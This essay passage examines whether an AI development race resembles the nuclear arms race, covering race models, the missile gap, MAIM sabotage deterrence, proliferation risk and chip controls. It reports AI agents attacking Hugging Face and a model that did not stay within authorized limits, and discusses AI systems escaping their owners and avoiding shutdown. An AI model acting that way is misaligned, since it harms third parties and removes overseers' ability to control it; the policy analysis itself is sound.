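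Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely in the model. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 points lets it choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close their rivals are have less reason to cut safety so much. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own. But when enmity and μ are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

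This doesn't mean that AI companies should keep their progress secret, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, the firms hold back if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. This setup seems closer to reality, since companies release many models and watch one another closely.

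The 2013 model also can't be evidence for premise 4. Its teams can't choose to stop, so somebody always builds the AI. The model shows how a race could make developers careless, but not that there will be a race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. Either can delay until it has learned to reduce the danger. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, so a close race is not always the most dangerous kind.

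An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports the part about gambling. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The race was simplified, so the experiment is weak evidence about heads of government, but it suggests that restricting a rival's progress could make the rival less careful.

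Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire by making states willing to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. This can happen in the two-developer game from earlier. With q at 7%, both developers hold back and there is no risk. If safety research lowers q to 2%, both race, their combined risk rises from zero to 4%, and each developer's payoff falls from 4 to −1. Lowering q further, to 0.1%, would leave a combined risk of only 0.2%, so the problem is safety work that makes a dangerous system look acceptable without making it very safe.

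Fudenberg and Koh find instead that faster safety research favours holding back. In their model, firms that hold back still advance as fast as safety research does, so they lose less by holding back when that research is faster. Which result applies to AI depends on whether developers would treat a safety advance as a new limit on their pace or as permission to go ahead.

### Germany's bomb and the missile gap

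The Manhattan Project began largely because physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But Germany never came close to a bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had captured papers that made this clear.

The project went on, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit on moral grounds. He later recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly announced terms. Truman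 didn't see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

This history gives premise 4 some support, because people did keep building something they feared. But it weakens the usual argument for the premise, because they continued after they stopped fearing a rival. Their reasons included curiosity, another war, and the money and effort already invested. If AI developers have similar reasons, an agreement that removed the fear of rivals might not be enough to stop them. The case is also less clear than it looks, because Szilard's petition was about using the bomb rather than building it, and few of the physicists thought the bomb could kill everyone once they were satisfied that it wouldn't ignite the air.

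American officials made the same kind of mistake about the Soviet Union. In 1956 a spy plane photographed a Soviet airbase full of bombers, and analysts estimated the size of the fleet by assuming other bases had as many. But the entire fleet was at that one base. The US Air Force responded to this "bomber gap" by expanding its own fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft.

From 1957 an official committee and the air force claimed that the Soviet Union was moving ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his campaign for president. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles and that the United States was well ahead. But the Americans had helped to bring about a real race, in which the Soviet Union built up its forces over the following decade and had more land-based long-range missiles than the United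 States by the early 1970s.

In terms of the games above, the Americans had wrong beliefs about what their rival was doing. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because their rivals test models internally for months before outsiders know what the models can do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to make developers more secretive, which would make such mistakes more common.

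### What China wants

The American argument for racing assumes that China is racing too. Kluth writes that Beijing, being slightly behind, sees no way to slow down without losing. That is a reasonable guess about any state in second place, but he gives no evidence for it.

In a 2017 national plan, China's government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it has spent heavily on making advanced chips at home. Its 2025 "AI Plus" policy mostly aimed to get factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AI with general human abilities, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superhuman AI as a long-term aim.

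None of this shows that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build superhuman AI before the United States does. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction about Washington, where the dominant aim in late 2024 was still a general lead in technology. A state can want that without racing to build a system it might not be able to control. But the lack of a published plan is only weak evidence that no crash programme exists, since the Manhattan Project was secret. According to the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that the Chinese government is aware of the danger. Such a government might hold back, or might decide, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, that letting its rival win would be worse.

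### How the AI race differs from the nuclear one

The arms race comparison is weakened by the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. States and companies have reasons to develop AI even if they have no rivals, so ending the arms race wouldn't end development. Coming second in a general-purpose technology is also usually survivable, because the loser can buy or copy what the winner has.

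Katzke and Futerman use this difference against the case for racing. They argue that being first would be decisive only if superhuman AI arrived in a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear forces. If progress were gradual, other states would keep up or interfere. But a sudden leap would also give developers the least time to work out how to control the system, so they would be most likely to lose control of it in the one case where being first could be decisive.

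This is a strong reply to anyone who argues for racing on the grounds that superhuman AI would be all-powerful. The winner of the nuclear race got a weapon it could control, but winning an AI race would benefit no one if nobody could control the AI. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controllable system would give the few people who controlled it overwhelming power over their own country, so racing to build one is a poor way to defend democracy.

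Developers may miss the contradiction even when others point it out. A government could believe both that superhuman AI would be decisive and that its own scientists are good enough to control it. It could also keep aiming for a slightly better system without ever deciding to build a superhuman one.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between the United States and China and the other between about five companies, "perhaps just two—at most a dozen". The fear of losing customers and investors is enough to keep the second race going, even if nobody fears conquest. However, American companies are all subject to one government that could make them slow down together, while no government has that power over both the United States and China.

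Mallory Stewart, who worked on arms control in the Biden administration, told Angry Planet that the danger from nuclear weapons is easier to grasp because their basic capabilities don't change. Limits that rivals agree on for this year's AI might mean little for next year's. Kluth sees a deeper flaw in the comparison, because the players in every Cold War game were people, while AI models might become players themselves and wouldn't necessarily share the human wish to avoid a catastrophe.

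### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

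Most of this isn't evidence against premise 4, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everybody to slow down and could say so without giving anything up. Actions a company takes alone are more informative. According to the news agency ANI (2026), the only one of Amodei's three steps that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match it. That step could make it easier for rivals to trust one another, but it doesn't slow anyone down.

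OpenAI has gone further in practice. After the Hugging Face attack it paused some training, and in September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models because of further incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the planned October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits. OpenAI did this without an agreement that its competitors would do the same, so premise 4 is false if it means that a developer will never stop for safety reasons. But OpenAI stopped because particular models had misbehaved, and it still aims to build more capable ones. A company also has commercial and legal reasons not to sell a product that breaks into other people's computers.

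In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company's restraint could achieve. His model covers the period from AI that automates the programming of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule limiting how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals also slow down, but less than they would under a common rule, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

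Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls his numbers illustrative. He also set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed, which means the model can't show that competition drives real companies. It does show why voluntary restraint by one company might disappoint, and why safety spending might not replace a limit on speed. In the model, making every company put a quarter of its computing power into safety would reduce the 75% only to about 54%.

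Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord can make each company safer but doesn't slow the race, because each still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

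President Trump has so far refused to go beyond voluntary measures. According to Ferguson, Trump postponed an order in May 2026 that would have let companies submit advanced models for government review before release, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. Ferguson also describes a political group, backed by one of OpenAI's founders, that opposes AI rules because it says they would help China. Kluth quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which is almost word for word the argument of premise 4, although it leaves out the possibility that nobody wins.

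Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither country has agreed to slow down. Talks could still help each government find out what the other is trying to build. American officials spent several years racing against a Soviet missile lead before they learned that it didn't exist.

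## Nuclear deterrence as a model for rivals in AI

The American and Soviet build-ups did not lead to nuclear war. The usual explanation is deterrence, in which each side holds back because it fears how the other would respond. Some people who expect a race to superhuman AI hope that threats could restrain it too. If they are right, premise 4 is in doubt, because governments might stop building a system they feared once their rivals threatened to wreck it.

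### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAD, each side has weapons that would survive a surprise attack, each would probably use them in reply, and each knows this about the other.

Submarines are especially useful for the first part, because an attacker has to find all of them. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The attacker would probably miss at least one, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

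The second part is less certain. A leader might decide not to retaliate, since retaliation can't save anyone once the missiles have landed. But the attacker can't count on that, and even a small chance of losing its cities outweighs almost anything it could gain.

Several conditions helped to make MAD fairly stable. Satellites and radar could detect a missile launch, and nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for something harmless. The main rivals were two governments, which set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. It deliberately left the cities of both countries exposed, so neither had to fear that the other would attack while protected from retaliation.

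Scholars disagree about how much MAD helped keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries also remembered the Second World War, had little reason to want each other's territory, and were sometimes lucky, as in the false alarm of 1983. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 or between India and Pakistan in 1999. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of MAD was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they were still arguing this 17 years later.

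### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapted nuclear deterrence to AI under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

In this model, a state close to sole control of superhuman AI endangers all the others. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may destroy everyone. The others therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. As a last resort, they could attack targets unrelated to AI. Because each state expects this, none tries to gain sole control.

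Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rough version of this standoff to arise by itself, but think governments should make it safer. Rivals would discuss which projects they won't tolerate, tell each other how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept inspections. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, describes MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states can move to something more stable.

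The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, with member countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM can start without a treaty because each rival acts for itself.

Despite the name, MAIM differs from MAD in most of the ways that matter:

| | MAD | MAIM |
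|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nuclear attack | Bid for sole control of superhuman AI |
| How rivals detect it | Satellites and radar | Spying, and later perhaps inspections |
| When they respond | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the threat does | Punishes | Mainly prevents |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| Gain from striking first | Small while enough weapons survive | Possibly decisive |

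Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They also think critics are wrong to demand that MAIM meet the conditions for MAD, because MAD has worked even when its assumptions didn't fully hold. But if the two work so differently, the success of MAD is little evidence that MAIM would succeed.

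### Prevention is a weak threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that gives in to a threat of sabotage and stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, holding back is worth 0, and failing because of sabotage is worth −10 because of the wasted spending. The state does better by racing unless the chance that sabotage succeeds is above 100/110, or about 91%. If failure is worth −1,000 because rivals would also attack the state's cities or economy, a chance of just over 9% is enough to deter it. MAD relies on threats of such retaliation. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably need them too, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

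Sabotage would also have to be very reliable, and MIRI doubts that it can be. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

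Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. The dispute is about how widely a project can be dispersed. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of ten data centres would probably miss at least one, just as with the submarines. But one data centre may not be enough to finish the project, whereas one submarine is enough to retaliate. So dispersal protects an AI project less than it protects a nuclear force, at least until developers can do the same work with much less computing power.

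Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if a rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose a less risky method of development, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are real benefits, but they would slow a race rather than deter it.

### A line that is hard to see

The clearest line Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is fully automated AI research, which they consider the most likely route to a decisive lead.

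Automation increases gradually, as it has in Anthropic's own research, whereas a nuclear attack either happens or doesn't. MAIM doesn't specify how much automation at an American company should lead China to attack. MIRI warns that a state could advance in steps too small for any of them to justify an attack. MIRI also thinks drawing the line at fully automated research would leave too little time, because some people expect such research to produce superhuman AI before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years, and that inspections could later make earlier lines enforceable.

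They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable point about vague threats, but everyone would know if the grid went down. With AI, it is also uncertain whether the forbidden act has happened.

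A clear red line can also fail to deter. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, even though Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. The article's conclusion that nuclear deterrence isn't working goes too far, because the loss of some bombers didn't threaten Russia's survival. But the case shows that a state may ignore a red line if it doubts that the other side will enforce it.

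In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that rivals could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage a harmless project. Or they might count chips and data centres and miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to build than competing American models.

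Inspections would help with both mistakes, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The objection is a little too strong, because spies can find a large data centre without an inspection. A state could also threaten to attack a data centre that it isn't allowed to inspect, though it might then be attacking a harmless project.

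### The temptation to strike early

In 1983 Soviet leaders could have waited for radar to confirm the satellite warning, because some of their weapons would have survived an attack. But a state that waits under MAIM might find that its rival's AI can already defeat any sabotage. Arnold expects this risk to tempt both sides to attack early. If one side believes the other is about to attack its project, it has a reason to attack first.

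Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He thinks the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of one. He is right about the weapons, but MAD also needed cities to stay exposed, which is why the two governments limited their defence. MAIM would similarly require states to leave their AI projects exposed. That is harder to accept, because an attack on a data centre is far less terrible than one on a city, so a rival is more likely to carry it out.

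Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates this temptation whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might for example prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

History suggests that nuclear powers rarely attack each other's projects. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet programme. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States has bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but none of those countries could have destroyed the attacker. This history of restraint makes a war over data centres less likely, but also makes the threat behind MAIM harder to believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,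 in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that North Korea built its bomb on the correct assumption that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He thinks a central way for MAIM to fail is that "the threat is real but not believed".

### Deterring an owner and controlling a system

Even if governments solved all these problems, deterrence would work only on those who understand the threat and have something to lose. An AI system that has escaped its owner has no cities to lose, and it may not care what happens to its owner's country. It might want to avoid being switched off, but people can't threaten to switch it off once they have lost the ability to do so.

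Threats also do little to prevent accidents. OpenAI never decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, and it didn't notice the attack for days. A foreign government's threat might have made the company more careful beforehand, much as the risk of a large fine does, but it couldn't have stopped the agents once they had started. During a standoff like MAIM, agents could even start a conflict by breaking into a foreign data centre, if its owner mistook this for state sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not anyone can tell who carried out an attack, but in this case the victim would badly need to know.

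They argue that deterring a project in time prevents loss of control, because the project never produces a system that could escape. They drew the line at fully automated research partly because AI systems would then be designing their successors with very little human oversight. Even a state's allies would have grounds to object, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

The best argument for MAIM is that it is supposed to stop dangerous AI from being built, whereas MAD let states build as many weapons as they liked. But MAIM protects people only if the threshold for sabotage covers every system capable of taking control, and if rivals notice the project in time and succeed in stopping it. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its work and hurry, which would leave less time and fewer outsiders to catch a mistake. If sabotage only delays the project, that helps only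 if someone uses the time to learn how to control the system.

Mazarr would replace the threats with restraint and protection. He thinks superhuman AI will arrive through many small and uneven advances, so there will be no single moment when one state can seize control of the world. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep pace with each other in development, and make their data centres and societies hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also build on what steadied the nuclear rivalry and want to make the American AI industry more resilient. They say their strategy isn't meant to restrict the pace of progress.

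If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, his proposal is a safer way for governments to coexist. It does less to address loss of control, although it includes work on controlling AI. A network of data centres that can withstand a Chinese attack may also be harder for anyone to shut down if the AI running on it gets out of control. Since both proposals allow development to continue, neither gives a reason to doubt premise 4.

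### Nuclear deterrence after superhuman AI

Superhuman AI might also undermine MAD itself. If better sensors and drones raised the chance of sinking each of the ten submarines from 90% to 99.9%, the chance of sinking them all would rise from 35% to 99%. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build enough hardware to make a disarming strike realistic, faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

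Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that AI would undermine deterrence. Warheads are simple devices, and the United States spreads its own among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles that no one can hack directly over a network. Churning seawater limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries, however intelligent the AI system trying to detect it. Communications are more vulnerable, because an AI system might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviewed two policy researchers who also think that deterrence will probably survive.

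Governments might react dangerously even if deterrence would have survived. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country that feared losing its arsenal could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

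Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear forces survive, a country with superhuman AI couldn't rule the world, because it couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. It could still win wars elsewhere, since a nuclear threat is believable only when a country's survival is at stake. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that lost the AI race would lose much of its influence abroad but could probably still defend its own territory.

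This weakens one of the two reasons for MAIM. A state whose nuclear forces are safe has less to fear from a rival that controls superhuman AI, and so less reason to risk a war by attacking the rival's data centres. The other reason, that the rival might lose control of the AI, is unaffected. Nuclear missiles can deter a government, but they would do little against an AI system with copies running in many countries, possibly including the one that owns the missiles.

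## Weapon proliferation and the spread of AI models

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous technology to more holders. A dangerous AI system would be harder to contain if many states, companies and individuals had copies. Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than American officials feared in the early 1960s, and this is probably the best historical evidence against premise 4. Many countries could have built a bomb and chose not to.

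### Uranium, a treaty and inspectors

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs use, and separating it from the rest takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Getting that much takes about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, even if no uranium-235 is lost. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, so a country needs a reactor to make it and a chemical plant to extract it. All of this is hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh what goes into a plant and what comes out.

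The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate about disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they complied. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and could expect help with it.

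IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of enriched uranium. They used to inspect mainly sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had been inspecting. Many countries have since agreed to allow wider access. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but can't force it to stop. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

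Klyman and Piliero argue in a 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this system has an advantage no AI agreement could have, because there is a "sharp distinction" between civil and military nuclear programmes. Under energy agreements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. No similar line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because a system that helps to design medicines could also help to design a nerve agent.

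They are right about AI but overstate how sharp the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 4% or so that most reactors use can also enrich it to the 90% that bombs use, and about three-quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%. This is why governments have argued for more than twenty years about Iran's centrifuges. For AI, the lack of a line between civilian and military uses matters more for misuse than for loss of control, since people could lose control of a system built to design medicines. To prevent loss of control, inspectors would need to know how capable a system is rather than what its owner wants it for.

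### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do, and no country has used one in war since 1945. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors only partly explain this record. Minval, a news site in Azerbaijan, describes the article in detail.

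South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States offered protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies and started to cooperate with their neighbours. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb because they were determined to have it and could withstand the pressure. Even France and China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, didn't join it until 1992.

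It is also hard to credit good management for the long peace. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The peace could still end. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more weapons.

This criticism is mostly fair. Kennedy was also giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, so the fact that there are fewer nuclear states than he feared doesn't show that the treaty worked. But the treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of American pressure. Inspections helped the United States find out which countries to press, and a country that had signed could no longer claim that a secret weapons programme was its own business. Each country that went without nuclear weapons also gave its neighbours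 one less reason to build them.

Several governments gave up nuclear weapons they could have built, so rivalry doesn't always lead countries to build a weapon. But for most of them the weapon cost a lot and earned nothing, whereas an AI company that stopped developing AI would give up its main source of income. South Korea and Taiwan also had an ally whose nuclear weapons protected them, so a similar deal for AI would probably have to offer countries the use of someone else's systems. Premise 4 is mainly about the leaders, and none of these cases shows a leading power stopping. The United States and the Soviet Union asked other countries to do without nuclear weapons while they kept building their own.

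### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed that every country, including itself, give up the bomb. The idea had support from the start. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that within days of Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a powerful international body to take charge of the bomb. In 1946 a book with the same title as her editorial, *One World or None*, became a bestseller, with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others.

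Oppenheimer also did much of the work on an official report that March. He and his co-authors thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could run a legal plant for years and then use it to make bombs. They wanted an international authority to own and operate every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from the uranium mines to the reactors. Any country that seized the plants on its territory would then alert the others long before it had a bomb.

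Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. While they argued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific and Soviet scientists kept working on theirs. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

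Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about AI. They conclude that radical plans can win broad support when a technology is very dangerous, but that this support may be weak and partly cynical. A government loses nothing by endorsing a plan that it expects its rival to reject. They also find that secrecy probably did harm, that scientists needed more political skill, and that governments mostly muddled through instead of following a grand strategy.

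Their first lesson applies directly to the executives who called for slower AI development in September 2026. The dispute about order would also come up again, because a country that is ahead in AI will want inspections before it stops, while one that is behind will want the leading country to stop before it lets inspectors in. Still, Stalin may never have accepted any plan that opened his country to foreign inspectors, so the failure of 1946 is weaker evidence of what would happen with other leaders.

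### Why more holders mean more risk

Suppose each of n holders has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its AI system over some period (the 2% is invented). The chance that at least one loses control is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 17% for nine holders, the number of nuclear states, and about 64% for 50.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same data. In the extreme case, the only risk is a 2% chance that everyone's training method has the same hidden flaw, so adding holders doesn't change the total risk. In a mixed case, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all holders fail, and each holder also has a 1% chance of failing by itself.

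| How failures are related | 9 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 64% |
| Half shared, half independent | 10% | 40% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

The last row measures only how often something goes wrong, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If one of 50 independent holders loses control, the other 49 still have working systems that could help to contain the escaped one. With a shared flaw, all 50 lose control together. Shared failures are better if a single escape would be irreversible, as premise 5 suggests, but worse if people could recover from one escape but not from 50.

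The assumption that each holder's chance stays fixed at 2% is just as doubtful. More holders usually means more competition, which gives each of them a reason to cut corners. With 50 holders, raising each one's chance from 2% to 4% would raise the total from 64% to 87%. Some holders are also more careful than others. With eight careful holders at 2% and one careless holder at 30%, the total is about 40%, mostly because of the careless one. Preventing that holder from getting the system would lower the total more than halving the number of careful holders.

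On the other hand, later holders could learn from earlier ones. Fifty holders would be no more dangerous than nine if each of the fifty reduced its risk to about 0.36%. Governments could help by sharing safety methods, even with rivals. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared coded-lock technology for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and they quote a former White House official, Jason Matheny, who wants to find an equivalent for AI. But nobody has a lock that would stop a superhuman AI itself from acting without permission, so governments have little to share for now.

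Some scholars, including the political scientist Kenneth Waltz in 1981, have argued that nuclear proliferation can make the world safer because each nuclear state would deter the others from attacking. Even if this is true of nuclear weapons, it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since threats can't deter a system that has escaped from its owners. The calculation above also doesn't apply to models that are too weak to escape or to do much harm afterwards. Each holder's chance of causing a disaster with such a model is close to zero, so adding more holders doesn't increase the danger.

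### Chips as the new uranium

If governments wanted to limit how many groups have the most capable AI models, they would probably start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024), explains why. Training these models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, in data centres that use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, which they can't do with an idea, and inspectors can count chips. Very few companies can make them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones.

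Enriched uranium is similar on each of these points. Klyman and Piliero, who think the nuclear comparison mostly fails, accept it here because a model can't exist without the chips. They add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so these two governments could decide much of what happens.

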